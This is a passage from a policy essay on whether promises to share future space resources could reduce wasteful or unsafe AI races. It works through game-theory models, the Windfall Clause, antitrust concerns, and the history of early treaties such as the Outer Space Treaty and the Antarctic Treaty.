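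### What waiting costs

The two sides have less to bargain over as the odds become more lopsided. Under Moorhouse's logarithmic assumptions, the surplus (what remains after each side gets the minimum it would accept) is 98 percent of all resources at even odds, 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 9 percent at 99 percent. Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favor, since its current estimate already reflects everything it knows. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward them increases it, so waiting shrinks the surplus on average.

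The trailing side has the most reason to agree quickly. The leader may prefer to hold out, but the trailing side can offer it a larger share in return for signing now.

The surplus figures exaggerate the loss from waiting, because a smaller surplus doesn't mean that any resources have been lost. Suppose two sides with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning wait until one becomes a 90 percent favorite, then split the surplus equally. The favorite gets about 70 percent of all resources and the other side 30 percent. Before they know which side will be the favorite, each values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 46 percent, slightly less than the 50 percent it could have had by agreeing immediately. If they wait until one side is a 99 percent favorite, the split is 96 to 4, and the prospect is worth only about 20 percent. The loss from waiting therefore starts small but becomes very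 large near the end, and governments may not notice when the odds begin to shift quickly.

In reply to Forethought and finm, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a compromise: agree on general principles now and trust wiser people to interpret them later. This would reduce the risk of making bad terms permanent. But it would also delay the actual division until the winner is known, when the winner would have far more say over what the principles meant.

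### Avoiding a wasteful race

Rivals might also use up part of the prize by fighting over it. Tullock developed a simple model of this problem to study lobbying. Suppose two rivals compete for unclaimed resources worth V, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined effort. If one spends x and the other y, the first ends up with

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

When two equal rivals compete for a prize, each does best by spending a quarter of its value, so together they use up half of it. The waste increases with more rivals, and five equal rivals would together spend 80 percent of the prize's value.

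If two equal rivals split the prize without racing, each gets V ÷ 2, compared with V ÷ 4 after the costs of a race. Even a side with linear utility should accept any guaranteed share above 25 percent. If one side's effort is four times as effective, so that it would win 80 percent of the prize, the minimum shares the two sides would accept become 64 percent and 4 percent, almost the same as for square-root utility without waste. Both sides therefore have a reason to make a deal to avoid waste, even if neither minds risk. But overconfidence can still prevent a deal, because if each side thinks it is the stronger one, they will together demand 128 percent of the prize.

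The amount of waste is very uncertain. Early on, rivals wouldn't have enough resources to spend a quarter of the prize's value. In the model, rivals with 10 units each and 10,000 at stake spend everything they own. That would be disastrous for people alive at the time, but the combined spending would equal only 0.2 percent of the prize. Later, extra spending might stop helping. Probes launched with a few seconds of the Sun's output would travel at nearly the speed of light, and using much more energy would shorten the trip only slightly. But rivals could spend the extra energy on more probes or on weapons.

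An agreement would prevent these losses only where it applied. The reader who proposed a joint superintelligence worries that two powers with separate territories could keep racing, threatening each other and fighting as they expanded. A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that sharing the prize might also reduce the pressure to deploy AI too early.

### Generosity about distant stars

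In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse also argues that governments might be unusually willing to put self-interest aside on questions such as who owns distant star systems, even if they know who will win. A particular country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive until a given date, so it should care less about gains in the far future. Governments might then vote generously to show that they are cooperative.

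A state with a 0.5 percent chance of ceasing to exist each year has about a 61 percent chance of lasting a century but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that probes at 99 percent of light speed could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade, but would need 30 billion years to reach most of the accessible galaxies. The discounting argument is therefore strong for other galaxies but weak for the nearest stars, which today's governments could expect to reach.

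Moorhouse says it is "not obvious this is borne out in practice", and he treats whether such agreements would last long enough to matter as a separate question. A vote is also poor evidence of goodwill if it requires no sacrifice from the government casting it. A government that doesn't care about distant galaxies has little reason to spend time negotiating over them or to enforce the result.

A government that places little value on resources it doesn't expect to reach would not give up much to insure its share of them. The insurance argument therefore works best for the solar system, where states have a lot to lose within decades, while the discounting argument works best for places that no present government expects to reach.

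### How uncertain the leading powers are

The parties that matter most may already have too good an idea of who will win. Most countries have almost no chance of leading in AI, and the United States is far ahead in launching rockets. In Moorhouse's example, if the US and Chinese governments both gave the United States a 99 percent chance of winning overall, the United States would demand at least 91 percent of all resources, while China would accept about 0.01 percent. A deal would still be possible, but the United States would dictate most of its terms.

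But a lead in rockets isn't the same as a lead in AI, and it is less certain who will win within a country than which country will win. Even someone sure that the United States will win can't know which company or politician will end up in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that power, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it. Domestic rules on who can control space resources may therefore be easier to agree on than a treaty with China.

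### States that want to be ahead

Some governments may care less about how much they have than about having more than their rivals. If two states care only about the gap between them, and value being ahead exactly as much as they dislike being behind, one side's gain is the other's loss. No deal can then be better for both than gambling on who will win, and even slight overconfidence about winning rules out an agreement.

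Governments probably fear being dominated more than they want to dominate. If so, an even split is better for them than an even chance of winning or losing everything. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of bargain in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which, as Forethought points out, limited missile defenses so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

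### Rulers who never have enough

People who control enormous wealth may value each addition to it as much as the last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that once the very rich have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend mostly on whatever loses its appeal most slowly. That could be helping others, but it could also be collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves. A ruler with tastes like these has no reason to insure against losing by agreeing in advance to share.

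A deal is still possible if only one side values resources linearly. At even odds, a linear ruler demands at least 50 percent and a logarithmic rival will accept as little as 1 percent, so any split that gives the linear ruler between 50 and 99 percent would work. The greedier side can expect better terms, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate how much they want.

Even insatiable rulers presumably want to stay in power at home. If losing the race would end a ruler's power, and the ruler values keeping it as much as half of the resources at stake, then a guaranteed 25 percent of the resources is as good to that ruler as a 50 percent chance of winning them all. But the desire to stay in power doesn't help much when rulers are overconfident. If two such rulers each felt 80 percent sure of winning, they would accept an even split only if they valued staying in power at least one and a half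 times as much as all the resources.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* offers a different reply. Suppose everyone values private projects a thousand times as much as a good they all want, such as large numbers of happy people. If a million people with equal resources all spend them on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have produced alone, and so is a thousand times better off by their own standards. This works even with linear utility, but it requires many participants. With only two, each has to value the shared good more than half as much as its private projects. The argument therefore supports spreading resources among many owners much more than it supports a deal between the United States and China.

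### Parties missing from the table

A country with no chance of winning has little to offer in this kind of bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes compromises as "necessarily weighted by power", and poorer states have very little power over AI or space. Harsanyi and Rawls would count these states' citizens equally with everyone else, but an agreement between the United States and China could ignore them completely and still leave both signatories better off.

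Bostrom and colleagues also argue that this would be unfair because a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the dangers of superintelligence, so she should get a share of the benefits too.

The great powers would give up very little by including everyone else. If they captured one millionth of the Sun's output and gave away 1 percent of that, the other countries would receive about 220,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. But the insurance argument gives the great powers no reason to share. Poorer states would have to ask for a share, and could cite the Outer Space Treaty's promise of benefit to all countries.

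## Promises to share space resources as a way to reduce AI racing

A guaranteed share for the loser might also make the race safer, because a developer that can accept losing has less reason to skip safety tests to win. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone if the United States credibly promised to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect Chinese sovereignty. The United States could then slow down at dangerous moments without fear of losing its lead.

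AI companies face a similar problem. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

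### How the gap between winning and losing affects risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

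Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

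(ε ÷ μ) × s × e = ε ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (ne), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

If teams know one another's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The leader chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is that margin, because the second team would then have to take too much risk to overtake it. Averaged over all possible margins, the chance of disaster in the same example is 67 percent, and close races are the most dangerous. This complicates negotiating a deal, because inspections that help rivals trust each other may also show them that they are nearly level.

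### A two-player example

Now suppose that both teams promise the loser a share q of the prize, so the winner keeps 1 − q. Without the promise, losing would be as bad as a disaster. With it, enmity becomes

e = 1 − (value of the loser's share ÷ value of the winner's share)

If the teams value resources linearly, a 20 percent share gives e = 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Each team then chooses s = 1 ÷ (2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.67, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 33 percent. The table shows the results for other shares, still with μ = 1.

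| Share promised to the loser | Risk, linear values, capabilities unknown | Risk, square-root values, capabilities unknown | Risk, linear values, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 44% | 25% | 63% |
| 20% | 33% | 0% | 56% |
| 30% | 13% | 0% | 46% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero-risk results depend on the model's assumption that enough precautions can make AI completely safe, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. With linear values and unknown capabilities, a promise to share 20 percent also raises each team's expected winnings from 25 to 33 percent of the prize, because the prize is more likely to survive.

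Promising to share a modest portion improves safety much less when rivals know they are nearly level. If the leader's margin is 0.1, promising to share 20 percent raises the leader's safety only from 0.10 to 0.13. The promised share would have to reach about 47 percent for the leader to choose complete safety.

Other models support the general idea but suggest that the share may need to be large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a prize worth half of the industry's eventual value. Reducing the prize to a quarter of that value lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent and lengthens the most dangerous stage of AI development from about 18 to 29 months. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

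In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts both players equally, so fear of it gives neither player a reason to let the other go first. The loser's share has to reach

X ÷ (I + 2X)

before the players wait as long as would be best for them jointly. X is the expected cost of catastrophe to each player, and I is the cost of deploying the AI. If the two costs are equal, the loser needs a third of the prize. If X is ten times I, the loser needs about 48 percent. A 20 percent share is enough only if X is no more than a third of I, which hardly describes a race that people fear could end in ruin.

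There is little direct evidence about how people would respond to a promise to share space resources. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose unsafe development, even in the version with the highest private risk. That fits the idea that people gamble to avoid losing, but it doesn't show that promising them a share would lead them to develop AI more safely.

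### Why one company's pledge achieves less

A company could promise a share of space resources without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But this makes losing less bad only for the rivals, not for the company itself. The table applies this to the two-team example, with linear values and unknown capabilities.

| Who promises the other 20 percent | Risk of disaster | Team A's expected winnings | Team B's expected winnings |
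|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Team A only | 43% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| Both | 33% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Team A loses slightly by pledging alone. If Team B has pledged, Team A still does very slightly better by not pledging (33.5 percent instead of 33.3). Yet both teams do much better if both pledge than if neither does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) recommends a mutual pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, which could solve this problem.

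### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The obligation works like income tax, with brackets that depend on how large a company's profits are compared with the world economy:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
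|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality and keep society stable. The argument about safer racing came later, when Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model.

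A pledge to donate to good causes can reduce racing if companies care about those causes, even though the losing company receives nothing. Suppose two companies each pledge half of the prize and value donated money half as much as their own. In the example above, the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 25 percent, and each company's expected payoff rises from 25 to 37.5 percent of the prize. If the companies place no value on the donations, the pledge doesn't improve safety, because it makes winning less valuable but leaves losing as bad for them as a disaster.

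Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Whether the winner would still pay after winning is a separate problem.

American company law probably allows such a pledge. Courts give managers wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to Facebook's 2005 stock options for Mark Zuckerberg, which were reasonable when the company issued them and later produced more than $5.3 billion. They estimate that a 1 percent chance of having to donate $488 billion a year from 2060 would cost a company about $650 million in present value. At a 20 percent chance, the cost would be $13 billion. The legal argument for the pledge therefore gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, which is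 a reason to sign early.

The clause applies to profits, but a company could hold asteroids or capture sunlight for its own use without making a profit. To cover space, it would have to apply to energy, material or computing power instead.

### Treaties between states

States can offer one another more than money. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access to AI and profits. Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If the leader stops sharing, the trailing country can threaten to start racing again, which it might not be able to do if it had been promised future payments instead. When the rewards for leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither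 too small nor too large.

The country leading in AI could share designs for space mining equipment or solar collectors, as well as a fraction of what its own equipment produces. Sharing designs would give the other country something useful before the race was over, but it would also raise security worries, since the same machinery could help a rival catch up militarily. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI benefit sharing* lists national security among the reasons governments restrict the sharing of AI itself.

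The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation, so the United States cannot give China a fifth of the asteroid belt. But it could promise a fifth of the output from American operations, or agree to leave certain asteroids for others to use.

### What companies and governments have promised

Existing offers are much more modest. *OpenAI wants to give us 5 of its success* quotes a press report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving the public a stake of about 5 percent in the company in early talks with the US administration. The stake would be modeled on Alaska's fund for sharing oil profits with residents. It would give American citizens a direct interest in OpenAI's success but do little for a rival company or for China.

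Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises to distribute superintelligence widely, meaning access to AI rather than a share of Meta's earnings from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, according to *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. The essay jokingly extrapolates from this that the reader's worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Amodei's pledge covers his own wealth and doesn't bind Anthropic.

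Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed and leaves each company with as much to gain from racing as before.

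None of these offers mentions a share of space resources. The nearest thing to a government promise is the Outer Space Treaty's general statement that the use of space should benefit all countries, which gives no country a definite share. Neither the leading AI companies nor the US and Chinese governments appear to have pledged one, though a little-noticed pledge is hard to rule out.

### Why space might suit such a promise

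Space resources are so plentiful that a losing country that received even 1 percent of the winner's gains could easily feed, house and defend its people.

Whether sharing space resources would calm a race depends on how much governments value additional resources. In the model, if value grows linearly or with the square root of resources, a larger prize doesn't change the risk, because the loser's share is still worth the same fraction of the winner's. If value grows logarithmically, a larger prize greatly reduces the risk. Suppose that a disaster is as bad as being left with one unit of resources, and the loser gets 1 percent of the prize. If the prize grows from 10,000 units to a billion times that, enmity falls from 0.50 to 0.15. When the rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 15 percent.

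*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that more resources would keep providing more of some things people want. A thousand galaxies could support about a thousand times as many years of life as one, and years of life may not lose their appeal as quickly as bigger houses do. Someone who thinks this way would not be satisfied with 1 percent. But governments have shown little sign of planning for billions of years of life, and a small fraction of the solar system's resources would be enough for most of their present aims.

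The other attraction is that nobody owns these resources yet. Promising China a fifth of future output from asteroids takes nothing from anyone's current income, whereas promising it a fifth of American tax revenue would anger taxpayers. Rulers have divided territory they barely knew about before. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to partition the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. The people already living there had no say. That problem should not arise on lifeless asteroids, but countries left out of a deal could still object.

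### Fear of domination

Governments may race mainly because they fear what a victorious rival would do to them. A promised share of space resources would do little to reassure rulers who expect the winner to overthrow them. In the two-player example, suppose that losing is as bad as a disaster and that fear of domination accounts for 80 percent of the harm they expect from losing. A promise that removed every other reason to fear losing would still leave e at 0.8 and the chance of disaster at about 38 percent.

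Some developers also race because they think a rival would be more careless. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, this belief gives the player who feels more responsible a reason to go first, which gets stronger as the possible disaster gets worse. Even splitting the prize equally does not remove that reason.

MacAskill's proposal partly answers this objection by combining a share of the benefits with protection for national sovereignty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that cooperation can reduce the chance that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. That seems right, but the protection would come mostly from limits on AI and military power. Sharing space resources could make those limits easier to accept, but it could hardly replace them.

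### Cheap and distant promises

Today's leaders give up nothing by promising to share galaxies, so such promises are easy to make and easy to ignore. A promise like this won't reduce a government's hostility if that government places no value on what it would receive in a million years. *On owning galaxies* questions the more basic assumption that today's property rights would survive superintelligence.

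Advocates can reply that a recipient may value a gift even if the giver gives up little. This is true only of resources the recipient expects to reach, so a serious offer would focus on the Sun and asteroids. It would probably also include something useful much sooner, such as access to AI or launches.

### Rewarding reckless entrants

A generous consolation prize could attract more competitors. In the two-player example, a 20 percent promise lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 33 percent. If the promise draws in a third team and the two losers split the 20 percent equally, the chance rises to 62 percent, which is worse than with two teams and no promise. This is because the extra team makes the race more dangerous and each loser gets only 10 percent.

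The signatories could prevent this by fixing the list of recipients in advance, or by giving the share to whole populations instead of AI developers. They could also make a developer forfeit its share if inspectors found that it had broken agreed safety rules. But a reckless developer that expected to win would care much less about forfeiting the loser's share, so the signatories would also have to penalize a winner that broke the rules.

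### Antitrust claims against joint pledges

Companies that agree to share space resources could be breaking competition law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Since public statements led to a lawsuit, a signed contract between the same companies surely could too.

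Profit-sharing may be harder to defend under antitrust law than a joint safety standard. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance allows for weighing the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. But in 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that pooled their profits, partly because pooling reduced their incentive to compete. A promise to share space resources with the loser of an AI race is also meant to reduce the incentive to compete.

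A company could reduce the antitrust risk by making its pledge alone, though the pledge would then do less for safety. Donating to the public, as in the Windfall Clause, looks less like a payment between competitors, but a contract that takes effect only when all the companies sign is still an agreement among competitors. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, as it did for some newspapers in 1970. A treaty between governments would mostly avoid the problem, since antitrust law is aimed at businesses.

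## What became of treaties written before the technology existed

Governments would have to sign a treaty on space resources long before anyone could use those resources on a large scale. They have signed similarly early agreements several times since 1899, including on bombers, orbital weapons and deep-sea mining. 80,000 Hours suggests that arms control may be easier when nobody has yet built or tested the weapon. History supports the idea that early agreements are easier to sign. It is much harder to tell whether they restrain anyone, because most have never prohibited something a powerful state badly wanted to do.

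### What counts as early and what counts as success

An agreement is early if no state can yet do on a useful scale what it covers. This is a matter of degree. Austria sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs over Venice in 1849, fifty years before the first ban on bombing from the air. When the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, either superpower could have put one there.

Success has at least three levels:

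1. The states most likely to gain the capability join the agreement.
2. They obey it.
3. They continue to obey it after this has become costly.

The most important test for space resources is whether parties kept a treaty when doing so was against their interests, because a first mover might gain an enormous amount by breaking its promise. The table applies these tests to nine agreements.

| Agreement | What states could already do | Did the most capable states join? | Did members obey? | Did obeying become costly? |
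|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague ban on bombing from balloons (1899) | Drop small bombs with poor aim | Most did, but few renewed it in 1907 | Yes, until it lapsed | Only after it lapsed |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Build bases and send troops | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Put nuclear weapons in orbit, but not settle or mine the Moon | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971) | Probably place nuclear weapons on the seabed | The superpowers did | Yes | No |
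| Ban on environmental warfare (1977) | Seed clouds | The superpowers did | No proven breach | No |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Land on the Moon, but not mine it | No | Untested | Not yet |
| Deep-seabed mining rules (1982, revised 1994) | Lift test loads of ore | Most did, but not the United States | So far | It is starting to |
| Antarctic mining ban (1991) | Look for minerals | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
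| Ban on blinding lasers (1995) | Build prototypes | Yes | Apparently | Slightly |

### The ban on bombing from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates considered a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon well enough to hit a chosen target, so bombing would endanger civilians for no military gain. But he thought better aircraft might one day decide battles quickly and save lives. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in December 1903, while the ban was still in force.

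By the time governments met again in 1907, airships could be steered. Britain and the United States accepted a renewal of the ban, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. The renewed ban applied only to wars in which every country fighting had accepted it, so it had no force in the First World War. Although the United States has dropped millions of tons of bombs since accepting the ban, it is technically still bound by it, because the ban was supposed to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place.

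The ban's five-year limit let governments reconsider it just as it began to matter. If the ban had been permanent, they would have had to renounce it openly, which might have slowed them down a little. But countries that refused even to renew the ban would probably have found a way out of a permanent one.

### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much better. In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. In 1959 twelve countries agreed to ban military activity and nuclear explosions there and to freeze the territorial claims. No country had to give up a claim, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen one. A similar clause for space could state that building solar collectors creates no right to the orbit they occupy.

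Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both kept observing the Antarctic Treaty and attending its meetings. This is reasonably good evidence that the rule itself mattered, although neither country would have gained much by fighting farther south.

The Antarctic Treaty's members took up mining later, and in 1988, after six years of negotiation, they adopted rules that would have allowed it under supervision. Australia and France then refused to ratify the rules, and in 1991 the members banned mining altogether. Companies had little reason to object, because most of the rock lies under thick ice and they could mine more cheaply elsewhere. From 2048, any voting member can call for a review of the ban, and by then robots may have made Antarctic mining worthwhile.

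### How the Outer Space Treaty came about

President Eisenhower proposed in September 1960 that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty should apply to celestial bodies, according to the US State Department's history of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (the Outer Space Treaty). The Soviet Union had rejected Western proposals to reserve space for peaceful purposes in 1957, when it was preparing to launch the first satellite and test its first intercontinental missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. It then refused to discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad until 1963, when the UN General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space.

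*The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025) describes a long disagreement among lawyers about whether it was too early to write rules. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, compared the task to drafting a highway code without knowing how modern cars perform. Others feared a repeat of the 1940s, when governments failed to put the atomic bomb under international control. Loftus Becker, a State Department lawyer, wanted to let practice settle the question. No country had objected when Sputnik flew over its territory, so satellites had in effect gained the right to fly over countries without a treaty.

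In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, predicted that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Less than six weeks into 1966, a Soviet probe made the first soft landing there. American officials began to worry that astronauts might arrive before diplomats had ruled out territorial claims. President Johnson proposed a treaty on May 7, 1966, and both superpowers submitted drafts on June 16. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 percent of the content when talks opened in July.

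The Outer Space Treaty may be the closest historical parallel to the veil of ignorance that advocates of early space governance hope to use. Neither superpower could be sure whose astronauts would reach the Moon first, and each gave up the right to claim it. But a claim to the Moon had little practical value in 1966, so each side gave up little in return for no longer having to fear that its rival would make one.

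#### What the negotiators argued about

The two drafts barely differed on sovereignty, but the dispute over satellite-tracking stations on Earth was much harder to resolve. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a station for one member of the treaty to offer every other member the same right to a station. Goldberg objected in the United Nations debate that this would place a growing, open-ended obligation on countries without space programs. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, also objected.

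The superpowers also disagreed about inspecting bases on the Moon. The United States wanted access at all times, while the Soviet Union would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviet Union eventually dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in exchange the United States accepted reciprocal visits with reasonable notice.

Countries without space programs won one important change. At Brazil's request, the negotiators moved the promise to use space for the benefit of all countries from the preamble into Article I, which is legally binding. More specific proposals were less successful. Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, wanted countries that explored space to provide facilities for those that did not. India's delegation thought it "disastrous" that the American draft restricted nuclear weapons but not conventional ones. Liberia's president, William Tubman,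 called for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration, so that humanity's understanding could catch up with its knowledge.

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Outer Space Treaty talks lists the definition of outer space among the problems still unresolved on November 30, 1966. On January 27, 1967, less than nine months after President Johnson proposed the treaty, governments signed it without a definition. The US Senate approved it 88 to 0, after Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior military officer, assured senators that it would not restrict American military programs in space. Wheeler expected spending on those programs to rise because the United States would need more satellites to check Soviet compliance.

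### Which clauses have held, and why

Members have kept most of the treaty's specific promises for almost 60 years, but usually because they had no good reason to break them.

| Clause | What has happened since 1967 | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| No national claims to territory | No major power has made one | Nobody could use the territory |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | No known breach | Missiles on Earth worked better |
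| No military bases on the Moon | No breach | Nobody had a use for one |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | No visits | There are no stations |
| Use of space for the benefit of all countries | No agreed duty to share anything | The wording is too vague to enforce |
| Consultation before harmful interference | China destroyed a satellite in 2007 without consulting others | China wanted to test the weapon |

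Two days before the signing ceremony for the treaty that banned orbiting nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a missile designed to carry a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit and then drop it on a target. Such a missile could approach the United States from the south, which American warning radars did not cover. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, said the weapon did not break the treaty because it would not complete a full orbit. Some American officials disagreed, but the White House did not want to damage a new treaty over a weapon it considered inferior to ordinary missiles.

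The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971. Buono cites a Russian military report from 1991 that attributes the program's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defense, which left the Soviet Union with little need to attack from an unexpected direction. The report did not credit international law. The nuclear ban has since faced what may be a more serious challenge. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

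It is unsettled whether a swarm of solar collectors counts as appropriation, and McNamara's narrow reading is a worrying precedent. Rivals might not challenge a first mover's claim that it doesn't if they hoped to build their own swarms or did not want the treaty to collapse.

The rule against territorial claims has had some effect of its own. When Congress required Apollo astronauts to plant American flags in 1969, it specified that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Ecuador and Uganda, which had both ratified the treaty, claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit stays over the same point on the equator, which makes the orbit very valuable for communications. Other governments rejected the claims and could cite the treaty in doing so, but the claimants had no means of keeping anyone out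 anyway. In 1988 the International Telecommunication Union completed a plan that reserved at least one orbital position for every country, so the claimants did gain something.

Historians disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Buono argues that it gave opponents of later space weapons a standard to appeal to, and that the superpowers might otherwise have pursued the US Air Force's plans for fighting in space. That seems plausible for weapons that governments only slightly wanted, but the treaty did little about those they really wanted. It did not restrict reconnaissance satellites or conventional weapons in orbit, and both superpowers went on to develop anti-satellite weapons.

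### Weapons on the seabed and in the weather

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from shore. The superpowers could probably have put some there, but submarines, which the treaty does not restrict, were a better place for missiles because they could move and were harder to find. The Soviet Union had proposed banning all military uses of the seabed, but the United States refused because it relied on underwater listening devices to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty therefore allowed equipment already in use and banned weapons that neither side needed.

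The 1977 convention on environmental warfare dealt with technology that was further off. Its negotiators had in mind artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and hurricanes that a country could steer toward its enemies. No country could do any of this at the time, and none is known to have done it since. States did have one weaker technique, cloud seeding, which the United States used over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to wash out enemy supply routes. The convention covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so a similar operation might still be legal.

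*Outer Space*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the convention among treaties that apply to space because the convention's definition of the environment includes outer space. The convention probably would not prohibit blocking launches with metal pellets, since it covers the manipulation of natural processes, and releasing pellets hardly qualifies.

These two treaties count as early rules that held, but they provide almost no evidence of restraint, because the world would probably look much the same without them.

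### Sharing the Moon and the deep sea

The Moon Agreement and the deep-seabed rules are more relevant to space resources because both were attempts to divide something valuable before anyone could extract it.

Buono's *Governing the Moon* credits the Argentine lawyer Aldo Armando Cocca more than anyone else for writing the Moon Agreement, which took about a decade to negotiate. The agreement declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for equitable sharing of the benefits, but it doesn't set the shares. Instead, its members promise to create an international system for managing extraction when extraction "is about to become feasible". This makes it an if-then agreement, but its trigger is vague and it has no rule ready to take effect.

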